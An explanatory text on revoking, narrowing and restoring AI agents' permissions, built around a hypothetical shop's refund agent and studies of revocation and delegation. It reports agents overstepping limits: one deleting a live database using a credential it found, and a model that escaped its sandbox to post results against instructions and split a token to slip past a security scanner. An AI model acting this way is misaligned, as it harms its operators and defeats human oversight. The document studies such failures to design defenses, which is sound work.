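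Stronger authentication doesn't stop the last two faults because the agent is genuine. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that static secrets and certificates authenticate a program effectively but don't verify its behavior. Approval can catch all three faults, but only if the employee has the relevant facts and reads them. Google's planned challenges combine the two approaches, since an employee may have to confirm a request as well as touch a security key.

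Requiring a new login may not stop a thief who can trigger prompts on the owner's phone, since the owner could eventually approve one out of habit. Key-bound tokens avoid this problem because nobody has to answer a prompt.

Raising the level can also help the shop find the cause. If the strange refunds stop once the refund service accepts only key-bound tokens, someone was probably using a copied token. If the refunds continue with valid proofs, they are most likely coming through the agent's own machine. The shop should then remove the agent's permission to issue refunds while it finds out whether malware, a customer's message or a mistake is the cause.

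## Reducing permissions and giving them back

If the shop takes away the support agent's permission to issue refunds, honest customers with broken parcels have to wait too. Removing fewer permissions can often limit the harm while the agent keeps working.

### Ways to reduce permissions

The methods below run from coarse to fine, although a deny rule can be as broad or as narrow as its author likes.

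| Method | Example at the shop | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool | The agent can't use the refund tool | The gateway between the agent and its tools |
| Switch to read-only | The agent can look up orders but not edit them | The database |
| Narrow the resources | The agent can refund only orders from the last 30 days | The refund service |
| Cap amounts or rates | The agent can issue 5 refunds an hour, none above $100 | The refund service, which keeps the count |
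| Add a deny rule | Nothing the agent's roles allow lets it refund to a new bank account | The system that evaluates permissions |

Deleting a tool from the list the model receives doesn't reliably remove the agent's access to it. The agent's software may still hold a token for the refund service, and an attacker who controls that software can use the token without the list. The gateway has to refuse the call, and so does the refund service if the agent can reach it directly.

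Read-only access stops an agent from changing records but not from copying them. It therefore works better for an agent that makes mistakes than for one that an attacker is using to collect customer data. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing, which would let the shop withdraw the writing role in one step. It also recommends limiting roles by resource, data type and operation (such as reading or exporting). A trust score like AgentCap's can trigger some of these reductions automatically.

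### Why a deny rule is faster

An agent often gets its permissions from roles it shares with other programs. An administrator who edits roles to take away the agent's permission to issue refunds has to find every role that grants it, work out what else uses each one, and keep the old version to restore later.

A deny rule avoids most of that work. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* states that in Amazon's cloud, an explicit deny overrides permissions that other policies grant. The administrator adds one rule that names the agent and the action, then deletes it to restore the earlier permissions exactly.

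AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* suggests writing the deny rule in advance without naming anyone, then filling in the name when necessary. The procedure is for employees' accounts, but the shop could prepare a rule for its agents the same way. Somebody on duty also needs the right to apply it. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that an administrator needs the PutRolePolicy permission to revoke a role's sessions with a deny rule. Few people should have this permission, because it also lets its holder widen the role's permissions.

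Deny rules pile up if nobody deletes them, and a year later an employee may spend a day finding out why a harmless request fails, so each rule needs a reason and a review date. Some systems have no deny rules. An OAuth scope, for example, can only permit something, so the shop has to remove the scope or have the refund service refuse the request.

### What the agent can still do

Removing a permission from one role may change nothing, because the agent may have the same permission from somewhere else. Within one system that adds permissions together, the agent's *effective permissions* are

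P = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ) \ D,

where each R is the set of permissions that one role or policy grants and D is the set that deny rules forbid. Suppose the support agent can issue refunds both through its own role and through a "customer care" group. An administrator who edits the role and forgets the group has shortened R₁ but left P as it was. A deny rule adds refunds to D, which removes them from P whatever the group allows.

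The formula doesn't cover indirect routes. If the shop's software automatically refunds any order marked as returned, an agent that can edit order records can still cause refunds after it has lost the refund permission. It is therefore safer to list the outcomes the shop wants to prevent and then look for every way the agent could cause each one.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, were possible for three coding agents. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts file editing, but the same 537 outcomes were possible as in its normal mode because the agent could still edit files by running commands. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the ability to run commands, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

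A third agent, Codex, has a Full Access mode in which all 599 outcomes were possible. In the mode that asks the user for approval, 597 were possible, though 279 of those required the user's approval. Switching Codex to the stricter mode therefore adds approvals but removes almost no permissions, so its effect depends on how carefully the user reads the prompts. These figures describe which outcomes each configuration allows and don't show how often an agent would cause them.

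Permissions that are harmless individually can also be risky in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but the agent can combine data from all of them and take a series of actions that nobody approved as a whole. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access, which an ordinary permission review can miss. In their review, Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined access among the main unsolved problems. The shop can check a handful of known bad combinations by hand, but nobody has a reliable way to find all of them.

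### Tokens that keep their old scope

Suppose an administrator removes the refund scope from the support agent's settings at the authorization server. The agent's current token still carries the scope, because the server included it when issuing the token. If the refund service reads permissions from the token, it will keep accepting the agent's refund requests until the token expires.

Renewing the access token may not remove the old permission either. By default, an OAuth server gives the renewed token the same scope as the original grant, so the agent could use its refresh token to keep the old permission for up to 30 days. Unless the server applies the new settings at renewal, the shop has to cancel both tokens and issue narrower ones.

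When an administrator changes an AWS role's policy, the change also applies to session credentials issued earlier, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. An administrator can also deny a single session without affecting the others, which helps if several agents share a role.

The shop can get the same effect by having the refund service reject all refund requests from this agent, whatever scope the agent's token has.

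### A cap of 5 refunds an hour

With a cap of 5 refunds an hour, the support agent can normally lose at most $250 an hour (5 × $50) instead of $1,000. The agent can still answer questions, look up orders and issue the most urgent refunds.

The cap also limits a thief using a script to $250 an hour at the average refund amount, instead of $60,000. This works only if the refund service itself counts the refunds and refuses the sixth, because a thief with a copied token doesn't run the agent's code.

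Several details determine whether the real limit is 5:

- The service should count refunds over the last 60 minutes. If the count resets on the hour, the agent can issue 5 refunds at 9:59 and 5 more at 10:00.
- The count should belong to the agent's identity. If it belongs to the token, the agent gets another 5 refunds each time it renews.
- The shop needs a limit on money as well, such as $250 an hour in total, in case a thief picks the most expensive orders.

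The cap slows legitimate refunds. Clearing the 12 refunds already in the queue would take more than two hours, and if demand stays at 20 an hour, another 15 customers would join the queue every hour. Employees can process the overflow by hand. If the alarm is genuine, the cap may cost slightly more than the $200 estimated earlier for having employees approve every refund, but it's a good choice at night because it doesn't need anyone's attention.

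### Finding the smallest workable set

An emergency cut can be rough, but for the longer term the shop needs to know which permissions the agent's work requires. It can start by describing the task. For example, to resolve a complaint about a broken parcel, the agent needs permission to read the complaint and the order, refund up to the price, and write to the customer. The shop can then check access logs for permissions the agent has never used or uses in unexpected ways.

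Logs are a poor measure of need, though. The agent may open each customer's full profile when the order record would be enough, because the profile tool is first in its list. It may also not yet have used a permission that it will need in January, when customers return Christmas presents. A shop that keeps only the permissions the agent has used will keep some that the agent doesn't need and remove some that it does.

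Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, measure need by experiment. They remove a tool in a sandbox, run the task again and see whether it still succeeds. The need for a tool is

N = Pr(success with the tool) − Pr(success without it).

If the agent resolves 95% of complaints with access to the customer profile and 94% without it, its need for that access is 1 percentage point, even if it opened the profile in every past case.

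Testing one tool at a time can give misleading results. Suppose the agent can find an order by its number or by the customer's email address. Removing either tool alone changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing both makes the task fail. The shop would have to test combinations of tools, and 20 tools have over a million combinations. Luo and colleagues therefore run 512 sandbox trials on each set of test tasks and train a model to predict the results for untested combinations.

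On 325 tasks with 160 tools, PRISM cut the number of tools per role by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of the tasks. The share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after taking over one tool fell from 100% to 15.9%. PRISM correctly identified whether a task needed a tool 88.7% of the time, so a company that cuts permissions this way should expect some legitimate work to fail. In 6.8% of sessions, PRISM couldn't determine which of two roles a new task needed, so it granted only the tools the roles had in common and asked the user to confirm the rest. All four models in the tests date from 2024, so newer agents may need different tools.

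The permissions an agent needs also vary between tasks. *SkillScope* (2026) treats an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorize it or the task can be completed without it. The support agent might have to send a customer's address to the courier to trace a lost parcel, but not to refund a broken one. If a single role covers both tasks, it has to allow sending addresses, so the agent can also send them while handling refunds.

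### Permissions that end with the subtask

One way to avoid this is to grant a permission for a single step and withdraw it afterward. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a June preprint, presents PORTICO, a system that does this for coding agents.

In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one program file and carry it over to a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO confirms that the task's written contract allows this and issues a temporary permission. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the permission from the options shown to the model and refuses any attempt to use it again. Some deny rules apply throughout, whatever permissions the agent has received.

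Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all 10 runs. When the agent later tried to reuse a permission, PORTICO refused in all 10 runs and the comparison system allowed it in all 10. In a separate check, PORTICO allowed none of 6 attempts to write to files, while the comparison system allowed all 6. Since the comparison system couldn't withdraw permissions, these results confirm that PORTICO's mechanism works, but they don't show how often an agent would reuse an old permission unprompted.

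Agents complete somewhat less work under tighter permissions. On a set of 37 coding tasks, each run five times, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs (87%), compared with 180 (97%) for a fixed list of allowed tools. A version that never granted anything beyond the initial permissions completed only 21%. In a supplementary test on real code repositories, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while leaving the permissions in place succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed a permission too early, and some agents didn't ask for a new one.

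PORTICO also assumes that every tool call passes through it and that a catalog correctly maps each call to the resource it touches and its effect. Somebody has to write a contract for each task, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes. The signal that a step is over has to come from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself, because the agent could misreport whether it has finished. If several calls run at once, PORTICO must check the permission again immediately before each one takes effect.

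Refunds fit this pattern fairly well, because the shop handles them one order at a time. A complaint about an order could give the agent permission to refund it once, up to its price. The permission would end when the refund service recorded the payment, so a manipulated agent couldn't refund the order twice. A false complaint would still trigger the permission, so the shop would have to check complaints some other way.

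### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a test environment. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided by itself to delete a storage volume to fix the problem. It assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, removed the live data, and Crane said it took nine seconds.

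The agent used a token that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. According to Crane's account, quoted in The Daily WTF, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove website domains, and he did not know that it could also delete storage. An agent effectively has the permissions of any working credential it can read, so reducing this agent's own permissions would have made no difference.

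Railway accepts part of the blame. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes Railway's tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and its OAuth access for outside applications. The PocketOS token covered the whole account, and Railway's setup page didn't make it obvious which type to choose. Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed, which is only partly convincing because the three types of token, as he describes them, limit where a request can act but not what it can do. A token for the live project might still have been able to delete that project's storage, even if the company needed it only for domains.

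No response to an alarm would have come in time. An administrator can't read an alert and write a deny rule in nine seconds, and a rate cap doesn't help when the first request does all the damage. The restriction had to be in place already, for example a rule that blocks the deletion of live storage without a person's approval.

Railway later recovered all the data. On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that storage deleted through its API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as storage deleted from the dashboard already did.

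### Giving access back

Before the shop gives the support agent its permissions back, it has to know what went wrong. A day without incident is not enough, since the agent may have behaved well only because the cap left it little room to do otherwise or because nobody sent it another hostile message.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI reduced and later restored the permissions of a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, researchers told the model to post some results only on Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub, because the benchmark's instructions said to do so. In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later.

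OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Then it replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access under monitoring and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

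The sequence is a good model for other companies, but the evidence that it worked is weak. OpenAI gives no detection rates, replayed only a small set of cases and graded the misses itself. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end, which did no harm only because it timed out. The post also does not name whoever approved the restart.

Suppose the shop finds that its agent was following an instruction hidden in a customer's message. It deletes the message from the agent's memory and has the refund service check each complaint against the order. It could then restore access in stages:

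| Stage | Largest hourly loss at $50 a refund | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| A test copy of the refund service | None | The agent receives the hostile message again, with variations, and no bad refund goes through |
| 5 refunds an hour | $250 | An employee checks 60 refunds and finds none wrong |
| 10 refunds an hour | $500 | An employee checks 60 more and finds none wrong |
| 20 refunds an hour | $1,000 | |

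The second stage takes at least 12 hours. If errors are independent, finding none in 60 refunds is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. The shop also learns little about how the agent handles hostile messages if none arrived during those hours, so replaying the original message matters more than a long run of ordinary refunds.

One named person should approve each stage and record the reason. The agent's owner is the natural choice, but an owner with a growing pile of unanswered complaints has a motive to hurry, so somebody else should approve the return to full pace. The agent should have no say in these decisions. In PORTICO, an agent can't reopen a closed permission by arguing for it, and a new grant needs a trusted event such as a person's approval.

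Deleting a deny rule restores every permission it blocked, including permissions the agent never needed. Before deleting it, the shop should check which of those permissions the agent worked well without. A week of good work without access to customer profiles is better evidence that the agent doesn't need that access than a year of logs from when it had it, because the week shows how the agent performs without the permission. This evidence covers only the kinds of complaint that came in that week.

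## Stopping work that has already started

Suppose the shop revokes its support agent's access and refresh tokens and stops the agent's process as soon as the alarm goes off. The 12 refunds in the queue, worth $600, still go out. The refund service checked the agent's token when it accepted each request, before adding the request to the queue. A separate payment program takes requests from the queue and sends the money, using its own credential for the bank. It doesn't check the agent's token, so revoking the token doesn't stop the refunds.

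### Where accepted work waits

Work can outlast the credential that started it in several places.

| Where the work waits | Example at the shop | Why revoking the agent's token doesn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A queue | 12 refunds waiting for payment | The payment program uses its own credential |
| A scheduled job | Store credit that the agent has set up for midnight | The scheduler runs the job under its own identity |
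| A reservation | $50 that the payment company has set aside for a refund | Completing the reservation may require only its number |
| A remote task | Letters to 40 customers that the mail agent is writing | The mail agent has its own credentials |

The usual signs of a successful stop don't prove that all the work has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* explains that a cancellation notice means only that a service has accepted a request to stop. MCP and A2A, two protocols that agents use to reach tools and other agents, both treat cancellation this way because remote work may already be too far along to stop. When a process ends, one program has stopped, but it may have handed work to other programs.

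A request that has already passed its permission check can still go through after the permission is removed. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this in Kafka, a widely used system for passing records between programs. The test paused a write request after its permission check, removed the program's permission to write, and waited until every server had applied the change. Kafka still completed the write when the request resumed. An empty queue also doesn't prove that work has stopped. NATS, a similar system, can report no stored or pending messages while a program is still acting on one it has already received.

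The *effect frontier* is Santos-Grueiro's term for the last point at which anyone can prevent an effect. For a refund, this is normally the moment the payment program instructs the bank. A stop applied at an earlier step can miss work that has already passed that step.

The repair for Kafka blocks new requests under the withdrawn permission and reports success only after earlier requests have finished. Those earlier writes can still happen, but not after the repair reports success. Santos-Grueiro showed that the repair works for one kind of write in a test deployment with a fixed set of servers. The shop can do the same by stopping its payment program from taking more refunds, then waiting for the payment in progress to finish before counting what is left.

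### When the stop controls fail

Many developers build agents on frameworks, software libraries that run the model's tool calls and provide controls for approving, canceling and timing out work. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a July preprint by an independent researcher, tested six of them: LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI and the JavaScript version of LangGraph. The tests used small fixed programs rather than a language model. The programs logged each action so that Khan could check whether it took effect after a control should have stopped it.

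| Failure | Example at the shop | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| An action runs while a parallel one waits for approval | The agent requests approval for a refund and, in the same step, emails the customer that the money is coming | All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action |
| Work repeats when the agent resumes | The agent issues store credit, waits for an approval, then issues the credit again | Both versions of LangGraph |
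| An action takes effect after cancellation | An employee cancels the run, but a refund already under way goes through | All six, for at least one kind of tool |
| An action takes effect after a timeout | The agent's software reports that a refund timed out, and the refund then goes through | Both versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI is missing from the first row because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run. Its timeout also failed in a different way, because CrewAI reported it only after the action had taken effect. The Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program.

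The first failure is the most serious because a person may reject the request too late to prevent the parallel action. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when this happens. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval pause ran before the decision. None of the 363 actions after the approval on the same path did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions in later steps. A developer using LangGraph can therefore avoid the problem by placing every risky action directly after its own approval.

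Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and gave them the three tasks most likely to trigger the failure. The risky action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with the DeepSeek model. Whenever a model requested the risky action together with another action, the risky one went through. The test setup largely guaranteed this, because the workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the risky action on another. How often the models made such combined requests is therefore more informative.

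Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of ordinary customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. In 71 sets of tool calls that included an action requiring approval, neither model combined such an action with a harmless lookup. Claude always requested these actions one at a time, but GPT-4o requested two or more together in 9 of its 52 sets. Khan calls the gap latent because the frameworks allow the failure, but the models usually call tools in ways that avoid it.

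Those habits are not a reliable safeguard. When Khan wrote tasks that required two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, the model requested the refund together with lookups in 95 of 100 runs.

Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, including repeated work and runs that continued after being canceled. None described an action running while someone was deciding whether to approve another. Users may not notice when this happens, but the reports provide no evidence that it is common.

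### A gate in front of every action

Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate. Before a tool acts, it sends the gate the identity of the agent's run and a key that names the action, such as "refund for order 1043". The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has canceled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse it.
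4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. A canceled run may continue computing, but the gate refuses any action it submits afterward. The key must stay the same when the agent retries an action, or the gate will treat the retry as a new action. The key must also be specific enough to distinguish separate actions. If the shop used only the customer's name, for example, the gate would refuse a legitimate refund on that customer's second order.

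With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked an action. In a small sample of 20 τ-bench conversations, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds, which is negligible for a payment.

The repair works only if every action passes through the gate, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, that tool's actions bypass it unnoticed. Khan therefore also tested operating-system rules that allow tools to connect only to the gate. Under those rules, a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service. Files and other local channels need separate restrictions. The tools also must not act when the gate is down, so an outage stops the agent's work.

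The gate can't recall an action it has released. If the shop puts the gate in front of the refund queue, the 12 refunds have already passed it, and a later cancellation won't stop them. To stop them, the shop needs a gate between the queue and the bank.

Some developers may instead consider a *durable-execution engine*, which records each completed step so that work can resume after a crash. In Khan's tests, one such engine, Temporal, did not repeat completed work after resuming, but the other three failures could still occur.

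### Checking authority at the moment of payment

A gate in front of the bank has to decide whether each refund is still authorized. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorization*, which requires a complete and current justification at the moment an action takes effect. For a refund, that would mean:

- the approval is still in force;
- the facts behind it are still true, for example that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime;
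- any required earlier step is complete, such as a check of the customer's photo;
- the order, amount and receiving account match the approval exactly;
- nobody has canceled the agent's run.

All five conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose an employee approves a refund, and the customer then changes the order. A second employee approves a refund for the changed order but withdraws that approval a minute later. A program that checks each condition separately finds that the first approval is still in force and that the second matches the current order, so it pays the refund even though no valid approval covers the changed order.

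The check and the payment must also be a single operation. If the program checks at 10:00:00 and pays at 10:00:02, withdrawing the approval in between doesn't stop the payment. When a different system stores the approvals, Santos-Grueiro has that system issue a single-use reservation for the exact action. The payment program uses up the reservation as it acts. The reservation should expire quickly, because the program may still pay after the approval is withdrawn.

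The shop can check the approval and mark the refund as sent in one database operation, but it can't include the bank's transfer in that operation. It can then send the bank an instruction with a unique number. If the connection fails and the program resends the instruction, a bank that recognizes such numbers will ignore the repeat.

Real products have failed these checks. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for three agent products, which described flaws that have all since been fixed. In 12, the product took an action that the approval did not cover. In the other 5, an approval stayed valid after the facts behind it had changed, such as when someone had rewritten the approved script. Santos-Grueiro's study of effect frontiers found a similar problem in a tool that lets agents merge code on GitHub. The tool can't specify which version a person reviewed, so in a controlled test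 it merged a different one. GitHub's own interface can refuse the merge if the code has changed.

Telling an agent that an approval has been withdrawn helps, but not reliably. In tests with five models, a timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but was less effective with Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead with the action, even when they had a tool that would have shown the approval was withdrawn.

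Checks at the service worked better. In software-release tasks with the three stronger models, a service without these checks published all 12 changes whose approval had been withdrawn, while a service with them published none. In 11 of the 12 cases with checks, the agent published to a test environment instead, which it had separate permission to do, so a refusal at the last moment doesn't have to end the agent's work.

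### Retiring an authority across several services

The support agent may have work waiting at the refund service, the mail agent and the payment company at once. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a September 2026 preprint, proposes a protocol for ending one original grant of authority everywhere and checking whether it has ended. At the shop, the grant might be the owner's decision to let the agent issue refunds.

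1. **The durable cut.** A central record retires the current version of the grant, say version 7, and saves the change so that it survives a crash. Nobody can obtain new authority under version 7 after that. The same entry fixes the list of services that the agent's work could reach and the messages already in transit.
2. **A barrier at each service.** Each service starts refusing actions under version 7. Because the services learn of the cut at different times, one may accept another refund before its barrier is in place. It has to give a receipt for each action it accepted before the barrier and show that the action can't lead to others.
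3. **An account of the messages.** Every message between services has a unique number, and each one sent must match exactly one outcome: accepted, refused or expired. Otherwise the refund service could truthfully report that it had nothing left to send, and the mail service that it had received nothing, while a message was on its way between them.
4. **A verdict.** The result is *quiescent* if every service has a barrier and all earlier work is accounted for. It is *not quiescent* if there is known work that could still take effect, and *indeterminate* if evidence is missing. Waiting longer does not by itself turn either of these into quiescent.

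Work that also has valid authority from another source can continue under that authority.

Money can still leave after a verdict of "quiescent". If the refund service makes its last check when a refund enters the queue, the 12 waiting refunds count as accepted before the barrier. The service can then provide 12 receipts and the verdict can be quiescent, but the $600 still goes out. The barrier stops the refunds if the last check happens at the moment of payment instead.

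The protocol produced the expected outcome in all 17 test cases. Seven tested whether an old action could still take effect. In the cases that compared ways of stopping the action, a worker program had scheduled it before anyone intervened, so the results show which step stopped it.

| Intervention | Cases | Result for the old action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cut without a barrier | 1 | Accepted |
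| Cut and barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut and barrier, followed by a restart or an attempt from an outdated copy of the program | 2 | Refused in both |

The other ten cases tested the accounting. For example, two cases with missing evidence came out as indeterminate, and two with an unfinished task or an undelivered message came out as not quiescent. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records.

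The tests ran locally, with harmless entries in a file standing in for real effects, and involved no payment company, mail service or cloud provider. The results support the protocol's logic, but they don't show that real services can install the barriers and issue the receipts, or how long that would take. A company would also need a complete list of the services its agent's work could reach. Many outside services probably offer neither a barrier nor a reliable way to find out what is still running, so a company using the protocol today would often get the verdict "indeterminate".

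### A procedure for the refund queue

The shop can apply the same ideas to its own queue without the full protocol. Suppose the payment program sends one refund every three minutes and an employee needs nine minutes to stop it. By then, three of the 12 refunds ($150) have gone out and nine ($450) remain.

1. **Hold.** The employee pauses payment of every refund that the support agent requested, while refunds from employees continue. This requires each queued refund to carry the identity of whoever requested it. The employee shouldn't delete the queue, because it contains honest customers' refunds and evidence of what the agent did.
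2. **Recheck.** The shop has withdrawn the agent's authority, so none of the nine refunds can go out under the old approval. An employee compares each one with the complaint, the order and any earlier refunds, then approves or rejects that exact payment. At three minutes each, this takes 27 minutes.
3. **Cancel or release.** Suppose seven refunds are genuine and two are not. The shop releases the seven, worth $350, and the payment program checks each new approval as it pays. It cancels the other two, worth $100, and keeps their keys on a list of refused payments so that a restarted agent can't submit them again.
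4. **Reverse.** The employee checks the three refunds that went out and finds that one, for $50, was wrong. The shop tries to get that money back.

Without the hold, the shop would have paid all three bad refunds, worth $150. If software had placed the hold as soon as the alarm went off, the shop would have paid none of them. The hold also stops any refunds that the agent requests before its access token expires, so the shop should place the hold first and then revoke the agent's credentials.

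A reversal is a new action that needs its own authority, and the suspended agent shouldn't carry it out. If the payment company has only reserved the $50, the shop has to release the reservation, because refusing the final payment may leave it in place. If the customer has already received the money, the shop may need their agreement to take it back. Each reversal also needs its own idempotency key, or a retry could charge the customer twice. The log should keep both the wrong payment and the correction, because repayment doesn't make the original payment authorized.

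### Effects that cannot be reversed

Whether the shop can undo an action depends on where its effects have gone.

| Effect | What the shop can do afterward |
|---|---|
| Unspent store credit | Cancel it |
| A changed order record | Restore the old value, if the shop kept it |
| A refund paid to an honest customer | Ask for the money back |
| A refund paid to a thief | Ask the bank to recover it, which may fail |
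| An email to a customer | Send a correction, but the customer may already have acted on the first message |
| Customer data sent to an outsider | Warn the people affected and change any exposed passwords, but nobody can make the recipient forget the data |
| A replacement parcel that has arrived | Ask for it back |

A built-in delay gives the shop time to stop some of these. If the mail system holds each message for ten minutes before sending it, an employee can still delete a wrong one. Similarly, Railway's 48-hour recovery period allows deleted storage to be restored. A delay helps only if someone notices the problem before the delay ends, and it makes every customer wait longer for an answer. The support agent rarely needs to export customer data in a hurry, so the shop can hold each export request until a person approves it.

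## Authority the agent has passed to other agents

A shop's support agent might direct a mail agent that has its own credentials. If the shop cuts off the support agent completely, the mail agent can still send letters that the support agent requested. The mail agent might in turn ask a translation agent to put a letter into French. When the shop withdraws the support agent's authority, it therefore has to decide which other agents should lose theirs.

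An agent can pass authority to another agent in several ways. The support agent might ask the authorization server for a narrower token, valid only for a letter to one customer, and give it to the mail agent. Some token formats let the support agent make the narrower token itself. Or the shop may have configured the mail agent to accept the support agent's requests, in which case the support agent passes no token and the delegation is recorded only in a settings file.

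The delegations form a graph, in which each agent is a point and each delegation an arrow. At the shop, the owner authorizes both the support agent and the billing agent, and both direct the mail agent:

owner → support agent → mail agent → translation agent

owner → billing agent → mail agent

The owner is a *root*, a source of authority that services trust without further proof. Two arrows point to the mail agent, which makes it harder to decide what should happen when the shop removes one.

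### Rules from 1970s databases

Database designers faced the same problem in the 1970s. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) sets out the rules for granting and revoking rights in System R, a database built at IBM. Whoever created a table could let other users read or change it, and could let them pass those rights on. Revoking a right was supposed to leave the system as if that grant had never happened. System R therefore also revoked whatever the recipient had passed on, and so on down the chain. A user who had the same right from an independent source kept it.

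Checking that a right comes from an independent source takes some care. Suppose the support agent passes a right to a second agent, which passes it back. If the owner then withdraws the right, the support agent still appears to have it from the second agent, even though the second agent got it from the support agent. System R avoided this by timestamping every grant and revoking any that the giver made before receiving a still-valid right to make it.

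Griffiths and Wade also noticed that users could lose control of rights they had granted. If A gave X a right to pass on to Y, and B gave X the same right, Y might keep it after A revoked the grant. They proposed *labeled grants*, which are revoked when the grant they came from is revoked, even if the user who passed on the right also has it from someone else.

In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified revocation methods by whether a revocation spreads to people further down the chain, whether it overrides grants from others, and whether a later grant can undo it. A deny rule, for example, overrides both existing and later grants.

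### Which agents should lose authority

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a preprint by independent researchers, define the correct result of a revocation for agents. Write G for the delegation graph, e for the delegation to be removed, and reach(G) for the agents that can be reached from a root by following the arrows. The agents that should lose authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

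that is, those reachable before the removal and unreachable after it. In other words, an agent loses its authority only if every path to it from a root used the removed delegation.

If the shop removes the arrow from the support agent to the mail agent, the owner's authority still reaches the mail agent through the billing agent, and the translation agent through the mail agent. T is empty, so both agents keep running. If the shop instead removes the owner's arrow to the support agent, T contains only the support agent.

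The shop needs a separate graph for each permission. If the support agent let the mail agent send apologies and the billing agent let it send invoices, the path through the billing agent doesn't give the mail agent permission to send apologies.

The rule also differs from System R's in that it ignores when authority was passed on. Suppose only the support agent directed the mail agent when it brought in the translation agent at 10:15, and the billing agent began directing the mail agent at 10:30. If the shop then removes the support agent's arrow, VERA leaves the translation agent running because a path still exists through the billing agent. System R would revoke the translation agent's right, because the mail agent had no other authority to pass on at 10:15. VERA's rule causes less disruption, but System R's is safer if the support agent was already compromised at 10:15.

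### Keeping the agent but stopping the work

The mail agent may keep running, but it has to stop acting on the support agent's requests. Otherwise the mail agent, which is still entitled to send letters, would keep exercising authority that the support agent has lost. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* calls this laundering.

Its protocol records every minimal set of grants that would justify a piece of work, and which of those sets the work is using. After a revocation, the work may continue only if another set justifies it without the revoked grant. The system must also make a new authorization decision, and the work must stay exactly the same.

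Suppose the mail agent is writing to 40 customers at the support agent's request when the support agent loses its authority. Six of the letters correct an invoice, which the billing agent could also have requested. After a fresh check, the mail agent can send those six under the billing agent's authority. It has to drop the other 34, which promise refunds or apologize for broken parcels. If the mail agent doesn't record who requested each letter, the shop can't separate them and has to hold all 40. A labeled grant would have the same effect on the mail agent's authority, since the grant would end when the support agent's authority did, even if the billing agent's remained.

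### Stopping too many agents or too few

Many systems use simpler methods than VERA's. One is to cancel the whole *subtree*, which is the agent at the end of the removed arrow and everything below it. This is correct if each agent has only one source of authority, but otherwise it also stops agents that still have authority from another source.

Another method is to follow the arrows only within one organization. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary tools tend to work this way, since an OAuth server, for example, revokes only the tokens it issued. Suppose the support agent also directs the shop's parcel agent, which directs the courier company's agent to book collections. A cancellation limited to the shop's systems would stop the parcel agent, but the courier's agent could keep booking collections at the shop's expense.

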